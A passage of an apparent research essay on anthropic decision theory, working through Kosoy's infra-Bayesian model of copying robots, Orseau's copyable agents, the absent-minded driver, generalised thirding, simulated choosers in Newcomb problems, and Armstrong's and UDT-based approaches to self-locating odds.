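Luck evens out over longer periods, so the sorting has to begin earlier. Suppose a million robots start and 2,000 cycles count. A robot that has landed in s0 every time chooses a. Each cycle, about half a million of these robots land in s0 and double, which brings their number back to a million. The other half million land in s1 and never double again. After 2,000 cycles, there are a million robots that have always landed in s0 and a billion others. If only the robots that have always landed in s0 double for 20 more cycles, they make up 99.9 percent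 of the population, and the average reward is close to 1.

This is the same situation as the copied lottery winner. By Kosoy's score, the population does better when it copies its winners after the drawing, even though no robot's chance of winning has improved and every robot that lost still has a successor. Kosoy offered infra-Bayesianism as the solution to the anthropic trilemma, but an agent that maximised this score would copy winners whenever it could. Anyone who thinks this shouldn't count as doing well needs a different score.

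### Does the guarantee reach the best average?

If Kosoy's conjecture is right, the hypothesis must guarantee at least 0.725, the reward robots can get by copying the lucky ones after 100 cycles. But Murphy can stop at cycle 100, before the lucky robots have multiplied. Any reward from Nirvana would then come too late to count, and the robot he draws has earned 0.55 per cycle on average. So this policy guarantees no more than 0.55.

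Once Murphy may guess policies that use memory, always choosing a isn't safe either. Among robots that always choose a, just under 1 in 1,000 remember s0 at most 51 times in 100 cycles. Murphy can guess that these unlucky robots continue to choose a after the cutoff, while all the others stop copying. This group then grows by half in every cycle, and after 35 cycles it makes up 99.9 percent of the simulated population. If an agent always chooses a, it almost certainly receives one of these histories. It acts exactly as Murphy guessed, so it never reaches Nirvana, and it earns at most 0.51 per cycle. The lower limit of 1/3 no longer protects it, because that limit applied to one round of copying, and over many rounds the share of robots that could expose Murphy shrinks towards zero.

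No other policy can guarantee more than 0.6. Murphy guesses the agent's policy correctly up to the cutoff. After that, he guesses that robots with worse memories copy themselves more often. The agent may prove this guess wrong, but too late for the reward to count. If n is late enough, the robots with the worst memories take over the simulated population.

Suppose a line follows the family tree forwards to the cutoff, with a fair coin toss choosing the branch at each split. It lands in s0 half the time, so it earns at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 per cycle on average. The worst memory in the population therefore can't average more than 0.6 per cycle.

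The hypothesis therefore guarantees at most 0.6, although the average robot gets 0.667 from always a and can get more by copying the lucky robots. If Murphy may guess any policy, the conjectured equality fails in Kosoy's example with the bonus added. A discount leads to the same conclusion as a cutoff, since with γ = 0.99 all cycles after 2,000 together have a weight of about 2 in a billion. Kosoy's lower bound on the average reward could still hold, but it would be too low to favour always a.

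One repair is to let Murphy guess only policies without memory, which restores the 0.667. But robots that learn use their memories, so the restricted hypothesis would no longer fit a population of learners. Kosoy's proposal is only a few paragraphs long, and a full version might restrict Murphy better.

### Other ways of counting robots

So far, each robot has counted once. If copies instead share the weight of their original, two successors each count half as much. This gives the same probabilities as following the tree forwards with a fair coin, so later copying doesn't affect the probability of the remembered toss. Always choosing b then earns 0.600 per cycle, compared with 0.500 for always choosing a.

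Sharing the weight also makes the trick of copying lucky robots fail, because a winner's copies have the same total weight as the original winner.

Kosoy compares such methods to frames of reference and claims that an agent can be rational in all of them at once, so it doesn't have to choose between them. This is possible even when one method favours a and the other favours b. The typical robot under one method has different memories from the typical robot under the other, and a policy can prescribe different actions for different memories.

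A program for the three-action example shows how this could work. Kosoy gives no example. For the first 400 cycles, each robot chooses between a and b by tossing a second fair coin. It counts the cycles in which its action matched its state, meaning a in s0 or b in s1. After those 400 cycles, it always chooses a if it counted more than 233 matches, and b otherwise.

A match produces two successors and a mismatch produces one. If each robot counts once, the average robot remembers about 267 matches, and more than 99.9 percent of robots go on to choose a. If copies share their weight, the average is 200 matches, and robots that go on to choose b have more than 99.9 percent of the weight. From then on, both groups grow by half in every cycle, so their relative sizes stay the same. Over a long life, the program earns 0.667 under the first method and 0.600 under the second. Under each method,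 this equals what the better of two fixed policies, always a or always b, would earn.

The program relies on 400 cycles of practice. If the robots met the coin only once, nothing in their memories would distinguish the two kinds, and the policy would have to favour one method. Kosoy's claim is therefore plausible for worlds in which the same pattern of copying recurs, but it doesn't settle how someone in Sleeping Beauty's position should count a single experiment.

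Elsewhere, Kosoy rejects counting copies altogether. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she developed with Appel, describes the universe from outside, and the agent looks for places where the universe runs its program with particular inputs. She says in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, that the number of copies doesn't matter in this theory. Two servers running the same program in separate rooms look like two copies, but she asks whether there would still be two if the servers stood side by side, or if one computer calculated every byte twice to guard against errors. She concludes that the number of copies isn't well defined, because there's no clear boundary between one copy and two.

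On this view, robots with different histories remain distinct because their programs have received different inputs. For the coin, we can count each history of tosses once, however many robots share it. In a large enough population, every possible sequence of tosses occurs under any policy, and half of these sequences begin with s0. The toss then looks fair again, and its probability no longer appears to depend on later actions.

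### Reward that counts when a robot earns it

The commenter who discussed the proposal with Kosoy contrasted her "selfish" rewards with "worldly" ones, which are a running total of what all the robots earn at each step.

The difference matters because a robot's successors inherit its memory of a win, but a running total counts the win only once. Suppose 100 robots go through two cycles with even tosses:

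| Policy | Earned in cycle 1 | Robots in cycle 2 | Earned in cycle 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 50 | 150 | 75 | 125 |
| a in s0, b in s1 | 55 | 200 | 110 | 165 |
| b in s0, a in s1 | 55 | 100 | 55 | 110 |
| Always b | 60 | 150 | 90 | 150 |

Half of the robots that toss land in s0 whatever they do next, so later copying can't change the odds of a toss already counted in the total, and the Newcomb-like effect disappears. A robot in s0 that chooses a gives up 0.1 now for an extra robot that will earn at least 0.5 on average in the next cycle. A robot in s1 that chooses b gets both the bonus and the extra robot. These choices maximize the total without any commitment, except in the final cycle, when every robot should take the bonus.

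Hahn and colleagues solve this kind of problem for computing jobs that split into smaller tasks. They prove that the optimal expected cost of several tasks is the sum of their separate optimal expected costs. The controller can therefore choose an action for each type of task by considering only what that task may lead to.

In one version of the example, a task on the reliable server has a 30 percent chance of an interruption. An interruption takes 0.1 hours and has a 30 percent chance of being replaced by two more. Its expected total time x satisfies x = 0.3 × 2x + 0.1, so x is 0.25 hours. This raises the expected time for the reliable server from 1.6 to 1.675 hours, slightly above the 1.667 hours for the unreliable one, so the best choice changes. The controller never has to consider what a typical surviving task remembers.

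Their proof that the learning method finds the best strategy applies to the total and requires all costs to be positive. It could be a starting point for robots with worldly rewards, but it doesn't test Kosoy's claim about the average memory. *Branching Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies episodes that branch like trees, but its branches come from lists of recommended items, and the agent isn't copied.

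In *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), an agent does copy itself to carry out a task. When the algorithm values a joint action, it includes only the best copy's optimisation reward. This third way of scoring suits a task that only one copy needs to complete, because failed attempts don't lower the score, whereas they would lower Kosoy's average.

### Orseau's agents that can be copied

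Laurent Orseau's framework, published in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, eds., 2014), is closer to Kosoy's model. Each agent occupies a slot, such as a computer or a robot body, and the environment can copy the agent into other slots or delete it. The agents don't interact, and they don't know which slot they are in unless they can tell from their observations.

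Orseau found no single obvious way to define the future of an agent that can be copied. The agent might care about one particular slot, about its first copy or about all its copies. His copy-centred agent cares about all of them and divides the weight equally among them at each split. If every copy had full weight, the sum of discounted rewards could be infinite, because the number of copies may grow faster than the discount shrinks their rewards.

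*Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014) repeatedly offers these agents a form of teleportation. An agent that stays gets a reward of R′. If it accepts, the environment copies it to a new slot, where the copy gets R. The original gets nothing, and the environment deletes it one step later.

An agent that never teleports earns R′/(1 − γ) in total. For a copy-centred agent that always teleports, half of the remaining weight goes to a doomed original each time, and the total is R/(2 − γ). So it accepts only if

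R > R′ × (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the reward for teleporting has to be more than 11 times the reward for staying, and with γ = 0.99, more than 101 times. An agent that cares only about its current slot always refuses to teleport.

Orseau also considers AIXI, the idealised Bayesian agent, which learns from its own history and knows nothing about slots. After enough experience, it teleports whenever R is clearly larger than R′. Any agent that can still choose has survived every earlier deletion and remembers only the rewards, so it never expects to be deleted. Kosoy's average robot would agree with AIXI, since a late survivor remembers almost nothing but rewards of R. The copy-centred agent needs a much larger R before it teleports, because it also gives weight to copies whose memories no later copy will inherit.

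Orseau (2014) puts the same question to people in a talk, *The Multi-Slot Framework*. Each night, somebody duplicates you in your sleep. One copy wakes up in a blue room and receives $100,000, and the other is painlessly killed in a red room. Suppose you have already been forced through this for 1,000 nights without payment and remember waking up in the blue room every time. Orseau asks whether you would now accept the deal. Your memories would be the same whether the procedure was safe or killed a copy of you every night.

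Orseau proves results about idealised agents that are not infra-Bayesian. His copy-centred agent values its future copies instead of scoring the memory of a robot drawn from a late population. No published proof, experiment or simulation appears to test Kosoy's population hypothesis. A simulation of the three-action example would be an easy first test, and could compare always taking action a with the policies that copy only the lucky robots or only the unlucky ones.

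## The absent-minded driver and the simulated chooser

Economists had already found a problem in which the odds depend on the agent's own policy, with one agent, no copies and no predictor. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his midnight drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

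### The plan and the odds at the exit

Because he can't tell the exits apart, he has to follow the same rule at both. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If he instead continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so he earns on average

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

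Now suppose he is at an exit and wonders which one it is. He reaches the first exit every night and the second on a fraction p of nights, so over many nights the first exit makes up 1/(1 + p) of all the exits he reaches. The probability that he is at the first exit therefore depends on his policy, even though the road is the same. It is 3/5 under the best plan, 1 if he always exits, and 1/2 if he always continues.

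These odds seem to undermine the plan. If the driver keeps them fixed at 3/5 and calculates the best probability of continuing from here on, he gets 1/3. He values that at 1.8, compared with 1.6 for staying with 2/3. Yet he wants the same things as when he left the bar, and he has learned nothing since, because he already knew then that he would reach an exit. Switching would also change the odds that made him want to switch. If he reconsiders his rule in this way, the only one he would not want to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which earns an average of just 1.19 a night.

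Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, summarise their argument: the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is, and he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, his options are

| | At the first exit (3/5) | At the second exit (2/5) | Average |
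|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |

The 2 in the first row is the expected payoff from getting home with probability 1/3 and ending up at the motel with probability 2/3. Both actions are worth 8/5, so he has no reason to abandon the plan, which makes the plan ratifiable.

Piccione and Rubinstein are not fully persuaded. They wonder why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he would face the same situation and reason the same way at the next exit. They imagine a program that calculates what to do at each exit. The driver can replace it, for the rest of the trip, with a program that continues with some other fixed probability. A driver who follows the best plan and accepts the 3/5 probability of being at the first exit would switch to a program that continues with probability 1/3, because he values it at 1.8.

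But a driver who always accepts the offer also accepts it at the first exit, so he uses 1/3 at both exits and earns an average of 1 a night instead of 4/3. His mistake is to use odds that assume he would have turned down the same offer earlier. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that there are several reasonable ways to analyse the problem, depending on what the driver can control.

### Generalised thirding

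The rule behind the 3/5 is called generalised thirding. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, define it as

P(being at s) = expected visits to s ÷ expected visits to all decision points

where the expectations depend on the agent's policy. In Sleeping Beauty, the expected numbers of wakings are 1/2 for heads and 1 for tails, which gives the thirder's answer.

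To see why these odds support the best plan, multiply the advantage of continuing over exiting by 1 + p, the expected number of exits reached:

1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (1 − 4) = 4 − 6p

The right-hand side is the slope of 4p − 3p², the plan's average payoff. Continuing is therefore better exactly when raising p would improve the plan, and the two actions are equally good at the best p. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal plan passes this test in every finite problem of this kind, however many times the agent's memory fails.

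Halfer odds don't have this property. If the driver divides each night's probability equally among the exits he reaches that night, he puts the first exit at 2/3. Continuing then seems worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, so he abandons the best plan. Three years before Elga's paper, Piccione and Rubinstein also constructed a bet against a halfer, in a problem with the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. A chance event leads with equal probability to one decision point or to two that the agent can't tell apart. At each point, the agent can take a bet that wins $1.10 if there is only one point and loses $1 if there are two. A halfer accepts every time and loses 45 cents on average, because he takes the bet twice when there are two points and so loses $2. Even so, Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view on which odds are right.

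The thirder's odds have a strange feature too, which Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) illustrate in *The Forgetful Passenger* with a passenger who has no control over the car. At each exit, the car leaves the highway with probability 1/2. A $30 ticket pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the chance of this is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, the passenger thinks he is twice as likely to be at the first as at the second, so he puts the chance at 1/3 and expects to gain $3.33. He knew all along that he would reach an exit, yet the ticket now looks worth buying because he may be at the second exit, where it is good value. He can't buy tickets only at the second exit, because he can't tell the two apart, but buying at every exit gains $5 a night on average.

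A policy can pass the test without being the best one. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, an online post that shares its title with the Aumann paper, adds that if the driver can't randomise, no policy passes. A driver who always continues could raise the average payoff from 1 to 2 by exiting now. One who always exits could raise the payoff to 4 by continuing now and leaving at the next exit. Always continuing is still the better of the two plans. The post recommends working out the best plan again at each exit and following it, without assigning a probability to being at the first exit.

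A calculation in the discussion below the post shows that the odds can easily mislead. Substituting 1/(1 + p) into the driver's expected payoff at an exit gives (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. But this formula counts the payoff twice on nights when he reaches both exits, although he receives it only once. Calculated at the bar, before he drives, the expected payoff of continuing with probability 0.53 is 1.28, less than the maximum of 4/3.

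### A driver who learns

The driver in the puzzle knows the road and its payoffs. Suppose instead that he has to learn what to do, and that his car keeps a log of every decision and the payoff at the end of that night. He still doesn't know which exit he is at, but between trips he can compare the average payoff after each action:

| Probability of continuing | Average after exiting | Average after continuing | Average per night |
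|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.89 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

The log records each exit as often as the driver reaches it, so it weights the exits by generalised thirding. He doesn't need to calculate self-locating odds or know how many exits there are. If he gradually shifts towards the action with the better record, his probability of continuing approaches 2/3 from either side. An ε-greedy driver would do worse, because he would keep switching between the two actions, as in Death in Damascus.

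In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the same kind of learner ends up taking both boxes, because its log doesn't include the event inside the predictor that determines whether the opaque box is full.

### The chooser as a simulation

Suppose the predictor works by running a simulation of the agent. An agent in front of the boxes then can't be sure that it is the real one. Cooper and colleagues credit this idea to several earlier writers and begin with an agent who gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If the agent is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 more. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. The advantage of one box is

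½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

So a causal theorist takes one box. With these amounts, a probability above 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation is enough. The argument assumes that the simulated agent cares about what the real agent receives. A simulated agent that cared only about what happened during the simulation would have no reason to give up anything.

The dispute over Sleeping Beauty arises again when the predictor is less reliable. Suppose the box is full with probability 75 percent if the agent takes one box and 25 percent if it takes both. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a coin. After heads, it fills the box at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. Only the real agent chooses after heads, while both the agent and its simulation choose after tails. A halfer puts the chance of being the simulation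 at 1/4, and a thirder at 1/3.

Both take one box when the transparent box holds $1,000, but they disagree when it holds $400,000. In the second case, taking one box earns $750,000 on average and taking both earns $650,000.

| | Chance of being the simulation | Expected gain from filling the box | Expected cost of leaving the $400,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/4 | $250,000 | $300,000 | Both boxes |
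| Thirder | 1/3 | $333,333 | $266,667 | One box |

As with the driver, only the thirder's odds lead a causal theorist to the better policy.

The predictor might only study the agent's past behaviour, without running anything that resembles the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent could still identify with the prediction, on the view that what counts as oneself should depend only on how it behaves. This is a much stronger claim than the original. A program has an ordinary reason to wonder whether it is the copy when a predictor runs one, but if the predictor reads a file on the agent, "I may be the prediction" is harder to understand as a belief about where one is.

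### How far the simulation argument reaches

Cooper and colleagues want to know whether every Newcomb-like problem can be handled in this way. They test the idea on Dorothea, who has robbed a bank with her twin Theodora and now plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her. Theodora decides twice, with a drug that erases her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora cooperates and 0 if only she does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

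F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can picture this as Theodora running three simulations of her for each decision. Theodora does what the majority of them choose with probability 5/6, and the opposite otherwise. She decides twice, so there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Generalised thirding therefore gives Dorothea a 1/7 probability of being the real one.

Three policies then satisfy a causal theorist. Their average payoffs follow from the rules of the game:

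| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Average payoff | Would a causal theorist keep to it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy, 0.88, is on the list, but so is the worst, 0.36. At both values a small change in p makes almost no difference to the payoff, so neither action looks better. Dorothea's self-locating odds support the best policy once she expects to follow it, but they don't always lead her to it. If she gradually adjusted p towards whichever action looked better, she would reach 0.88 from any starting point between 0.36 and 1, and 0 from any starting point below 0.36.

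In a second version, a square root relates Theodora's behaviour to Dorothea's, and no finite number of sampled choices reproduces this relation exactly. Cooper and colleagues approximate it with more and more simulations, a method that works for any continuous dependence. If the dependence is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere, another option is to match it only near the policy that the agent expects to follow.

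Their most general method does not use simulations. It multiplies the expected visits to each decision point by a weight, and uses a rule to translate the agent's action into the behaviour of whoever acts there. The weight and the rule together must match how that behaviour responds to a small change in the agent's policy. Whenever the behaviour depends differentiably on the policy, a causal theorist with such beliefs accepts a policy exactly when no small shift towards any action would improve its expected payoff, a condition the best policies always meet.

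But the weights are not unique. In the second version, Cooper and colleagues' local simulation gives Dorothea a probability of 1/3 of being herself, while their general method, with the weights they choose, gives 1/6. She should cooperate either way. Because the probability can change from 1/3 to 1/6 while her evidence and choice stay the same, it looks more like a step in a calculation than an estimate of where she is.

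Cooper and colleagues' result requires the dependence to be continuous. They report that for some dependences with sudden jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs always makes the best policy acceptable to a causal theorist. The result also requires their assumption that different decisions draw their random numbers independently.

Cooper and colleagues start with a predictor and treat the agent as one of several copies. Kosoy works in the opposite direction, from copies to a world that seems to contain a predictor. A simulated agent chooses before the box is filled, so a causal theorist can take one box in order to fill it. This reasoning doesn't carry over to the three-action example, because no robot acts before the coin toss on which the reward depends. A robot that sees s0 knows that the coin has landed, so even if it is unsure which robot it is, it has no causal reason to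 give up its own bonus.

The simulation argument is also hard to learn from experience. If the agent had a record of the simulated choices, each with the money the real agent later received, one-boxing would be ahead by $499,500 in the first example. But the predictor normally deletes the simulation, and the agent remembers only real choices, in which two-boxing always earned $1,000 more. The agent could form the right odds only if it knew beforehand how the prediction depends on its policy, or if it varied its policy over long periods and compared the results, as Chen and Huang's algorithm does.

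### Decisions without self-locating odds

Armstrong asks what Beauty would commit to before the experiment. In his approach, anthropic decision theory, she uses only the ordinary probability of the coin. At each waking she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most she will pay depends on how she values her other wakings, or the other copy in the incubator version.

| What she cares about | Expected gain at price x | Highest price |
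|---|---|---|
| A cause, or the total welfare of all copies | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of all copies | ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x | £1/2 |
| One particular person, who may not exist after heads | ½ × (1 − x) − ¼ × x | £2/3 |
| Herself after tails, and whoever exists after heads | ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x | £1/2 |

The last two rows are both forms of selfishness. In the incubator, the two possible people are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. After heads, only one of them exists, with equal probability for each. A loss after heads matters to Sleeping Beauty only half the time if she cares about nobody else, but every time if she thinks of herself as whoever has her psychology.

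In the second row, the price Beauty pays also depends on whom she includes in the average. She pays £0.50 if it covers only her copies, £0.65 if it also includes ten other people, and £0.66 if it includes a hundred others. Armstrong compares this to a well-known difficulty with self-sampling, where enlarging the reference class changes the probabilities. On his account, the dispute about what Beauty should believe is partly about whom she should care about.

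The same idea changes the assessment of Kosoy's robots. Suppose each robot cares about the average reward that all living robots remember, not only its own. If all the others choose a, one robot's switch to b lowers this average in either state, so a causal theorist with this aim keeps choosing a even after seeing the toss. "Always b" is no longer stable, because one robot switching to a would raise the average in both states. The conflict between the individual robot and the policy therefore comes from scoring the population by an average that no robot in the original case is trying to raise.

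Armstrong extends his approach to agents that aren't identical with what he calls self-confirming linkings. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents can reach, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true once both believe it. Two identical players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, so their belief is true. If they believe they will choose differently, they both defect, and their belief is false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. When agents want different things, they must also agree on how to share the gains, a problem Armstrong leaves open.

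All of this assumes that Beauty knows the coin is fair. A robot that doesn't know the coin's odds has to learn them from memories that copying has distorted. It could still choose a policy in advance by giving a prior probability to each combination of coin and copying rule and deciding how to act after every possible history. But this takes a great deal of computation, and the prior has to include the right combination. A robot that cared about the population's average would also be unable to observe that average, because it remembers only its own line of descent.

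### Keeping the odds

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues against letting decisions determine what one should believe about one's place in the world. The argument concerns followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) who also use self-indication or a broad version of self-sampling.

The main objection to such agents is a pair of bets. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $15.20 if the coin lands heads and loses $14.90 if it lands tails. At each waking, she can take another that loses $19.90 after heads and wins $5.10 after tails. The Sunday bet is favourable to anyone. An evidential thirder also likes the second bet, since she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win twice if she accepts:

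2/3 × $10.20 − 1/3 × $19.90 = $0.17

If she takes every bet, she loses $4.70 whichever way the coin lands. Critics say she counts the second waking twice, once in the probability and again in the winnings. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer each count it only once and refuse the second bet.

The reply depends on whether Beauty can commit herself on Sunday. If she can, she sees that the combination of bets is a sure loss and commits to taking only the first. If she can't, she has to decide after waking, when she believes that tails is more likely and that her choice is evidence about her choice at the other waking. It is then reasonable to act on both beliefs, because the Sunday bet is already made and it is too late to make the plan she would have liked.

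Another part of the defence is that beliefs shouldn't depend on values. The pair of bets is a problem for a thirder only if she accepts evidential decision theory and cares about what happens at her other waking. If that were a reason to change her probability for heads, she would have to change it again whenever she became more confident in causal decision theory or less altruistic. According to the post, there is no other subject on which beliefs should follow values in this way. The post adds that an evidential theorist who doesn't update on her position can also accept bets that guarantee a loss, in cases where agents make the same choice without having the same evidence.

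This defence is persuasive about belief, especially for an agent that has to learn. A robot that wants to know how its world works can't choose the coin's odds to suit how much it cares about its copies. But agents that can't commit themselves still lose money. If Beauty went through the experiment every week, she would lose $4.70 each time and see the loss in her bank balance. To learn from those losses, she would have to evaluate the Sunday bet and the bets after waking as one policy, which is the method she was trying to avoid.

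### Can an agent learn which odds to use?

*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* is a proposal for reconciling the two sides. It describes an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and whose behaviour changes as though it were learning whether self-sampling or self-indication is correct.

The agent plays a game in which an unlikely event creates many copies of it. Suppose the odds of the event are 1 to 10, and that it leads to 100 copies, while without it the agent remains a single individual. Before each round, the agent chooses whether each resulting individual should get a dollar if the event happens or if it doesn't. Everyone who exists after a round remembers the earlier rounds and plays again. Under self-sampling, the odds are 10 to 1 that the agent will not find itself copied. Self-indication multiplies the weight of the event by 100, so the odds are 10 to 1 that it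 will.

Suppose the original agent gives the two methods equal weight when valuing its copies' welfare. The copies will still bet according to what they remember. One that remembers five rounds with copying and three without has a history that is 100 times as likely under self-indication as under self-sampling, because each round shifts the ratio by a factor of 10 and two more rounds favour self-indication than self-sampling. Its next bet mostly affects descendants that matter much more under self-indication, so under the original policy it bets on being copied again. A copy with the opposite history bets against being copied again.

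Each copy therefore behaves as if it had learned which method is right, but the copies don't all settle on the same method. As a participant in the discussion points out, if many people tried this, most of the agents at the end would believe in self-indication, while most descendants of most of the original people would believe in self-sampling. More rounds wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because under each method, typical observers are expected to find that method confirmed. Kosoy's claim that a robot can be rational under several ways of counting at once also relies on robots with different memories acting differently.

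Another participant objects that nearly any pattern of learning could arise in this way. Suppose an agent goes through ten coin tosses and is copied after each tails. It cares about money for copies that remember heads, tails, heads, but hardly at all once they have seen the next toss. Its copies will then bet as though they had updated their beliefs, even though no sensible rule of probability would produce those updates. What the copies appear to learn depends on how much the original agent cared about each possible history. The proposer agrees that nobody can tell from a neutral standpoint what is being learned.
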